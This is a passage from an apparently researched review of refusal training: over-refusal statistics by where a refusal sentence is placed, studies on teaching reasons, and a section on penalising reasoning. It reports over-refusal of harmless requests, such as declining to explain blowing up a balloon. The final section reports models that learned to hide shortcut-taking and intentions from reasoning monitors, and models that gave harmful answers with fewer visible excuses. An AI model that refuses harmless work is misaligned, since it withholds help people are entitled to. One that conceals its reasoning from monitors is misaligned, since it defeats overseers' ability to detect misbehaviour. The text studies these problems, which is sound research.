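| Refusal sentence, then explanation | 39% / 2% | 1.8 | 49% / 1% | 2.3 |
| Refusal sentence in the middle | 58% / 3% | 2.1 | 57% / 3% | 2.1 |
| Refusal sentence at the end | 60% / 2% | 2.3 | 60% / 3% | 2.1 |
| Refusal sentence only | 48% / 3% | 1.8 | 56% / 5% | 1.8 |
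| Explanation only | 71% / 2% | 2.6 | 75% / 4% | 2.4 |
| Explanation in general terms | 66% / 3% | 2.3 | 69% / 4% | 2.2 |
| Explanation that names the act | 80% / 4% | 2.6 | 83% / 6% | 2.5 |

Training on explanations alone, without the refusal sentence, reduced over-refusal in both models. Llama also became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones (measured by d′). Mistral's d′ hardly changed, so its over-refusal fell mostly because its threshold for refusing rose. On a second set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 2% to 6% in Llama and from 0% to 6% in Mistral. Neither model became more vulnerable to disguised requests. Average attack success across four benchmarks was within a percentage point of its level when training included the refusal sentence.

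Kim and Kim argue that training on a stock refusal sentence teaches a model to react to alarming words. After training on a refusal sentence followed by an explanation, Llama declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training on explanations alone, it explained how to blow up the balloon but still warned against blowing up a house. An explanation that names the act, such as counterfeiting money, can help the model connect its refusal with what the user wants to do.

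Moving the apology sentence to the end let Llama answer 21 percentage points more of the harmless prompts. This fits the evidence that a response's opening largely determines what follows. A model that has learned to begin with an apology starts refusing before it has said anything about the request. But these were base models without long reasoning, so the result may not apply to a reasoning model that examines the request before it starts its answer.

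### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied a broader version of this idea in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), asking which kinds of training carry over to situations unlike the training examples. In experiments on older Claude models, they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though the test required it to act rather than advise. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

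The last comparison suggests that any defence in this section may look better than it is if it was trained on harmful requests and then tested on similar ones. But Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehaviour in dilemmas, so their results don't show that teaching reasons would improve refusal or reduce over-refusal.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger found less benefit from giving reasons for rules. They compared a constitution of bare rules with one that presented the rules as assigned and one that derived them from a value. After the training that rewarded harmful answers, models with the three constitutions were about equally harmful and made excuses equally often. The value was loyalty to the United States, which is a strange reason to refuse to help with a crime, so a more natural justification might have worked better.

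### Penalties on the reasoning itself

Many models write down their excuses before complying, but penalising those excuses may teach models to hide them. In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google described a training run in which it mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had similarly found that training models against a monitor of their reasoning taught them to hide their intentions.

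Neither case involved harmful requests, but the same could happen with refusal. Gpt-oss-20b learned to give harmful answers about as often as the character-trained models but made far fewer excuses. Penalizing excuses could therefore produce a model that complies just as often but shows no warning signs in its reasoning trace.

This risk is greatest when training rewards or penalises a model for the content of its own traces. Deliberative alignment avoids this in its reinforcement learning stage by hiding the reasoning from the judge, and Khursheed, Morris and Roger did not supervise the reasoning in theirs. Training a model to imitate example traces, as in STAR-1 and the earlier stages of deliberative alignment, puts less pressure on it to conceal its reasoning. But it teaches the model what safe reasoning looks like, and the model can learn to write such reasoning without relying on it.
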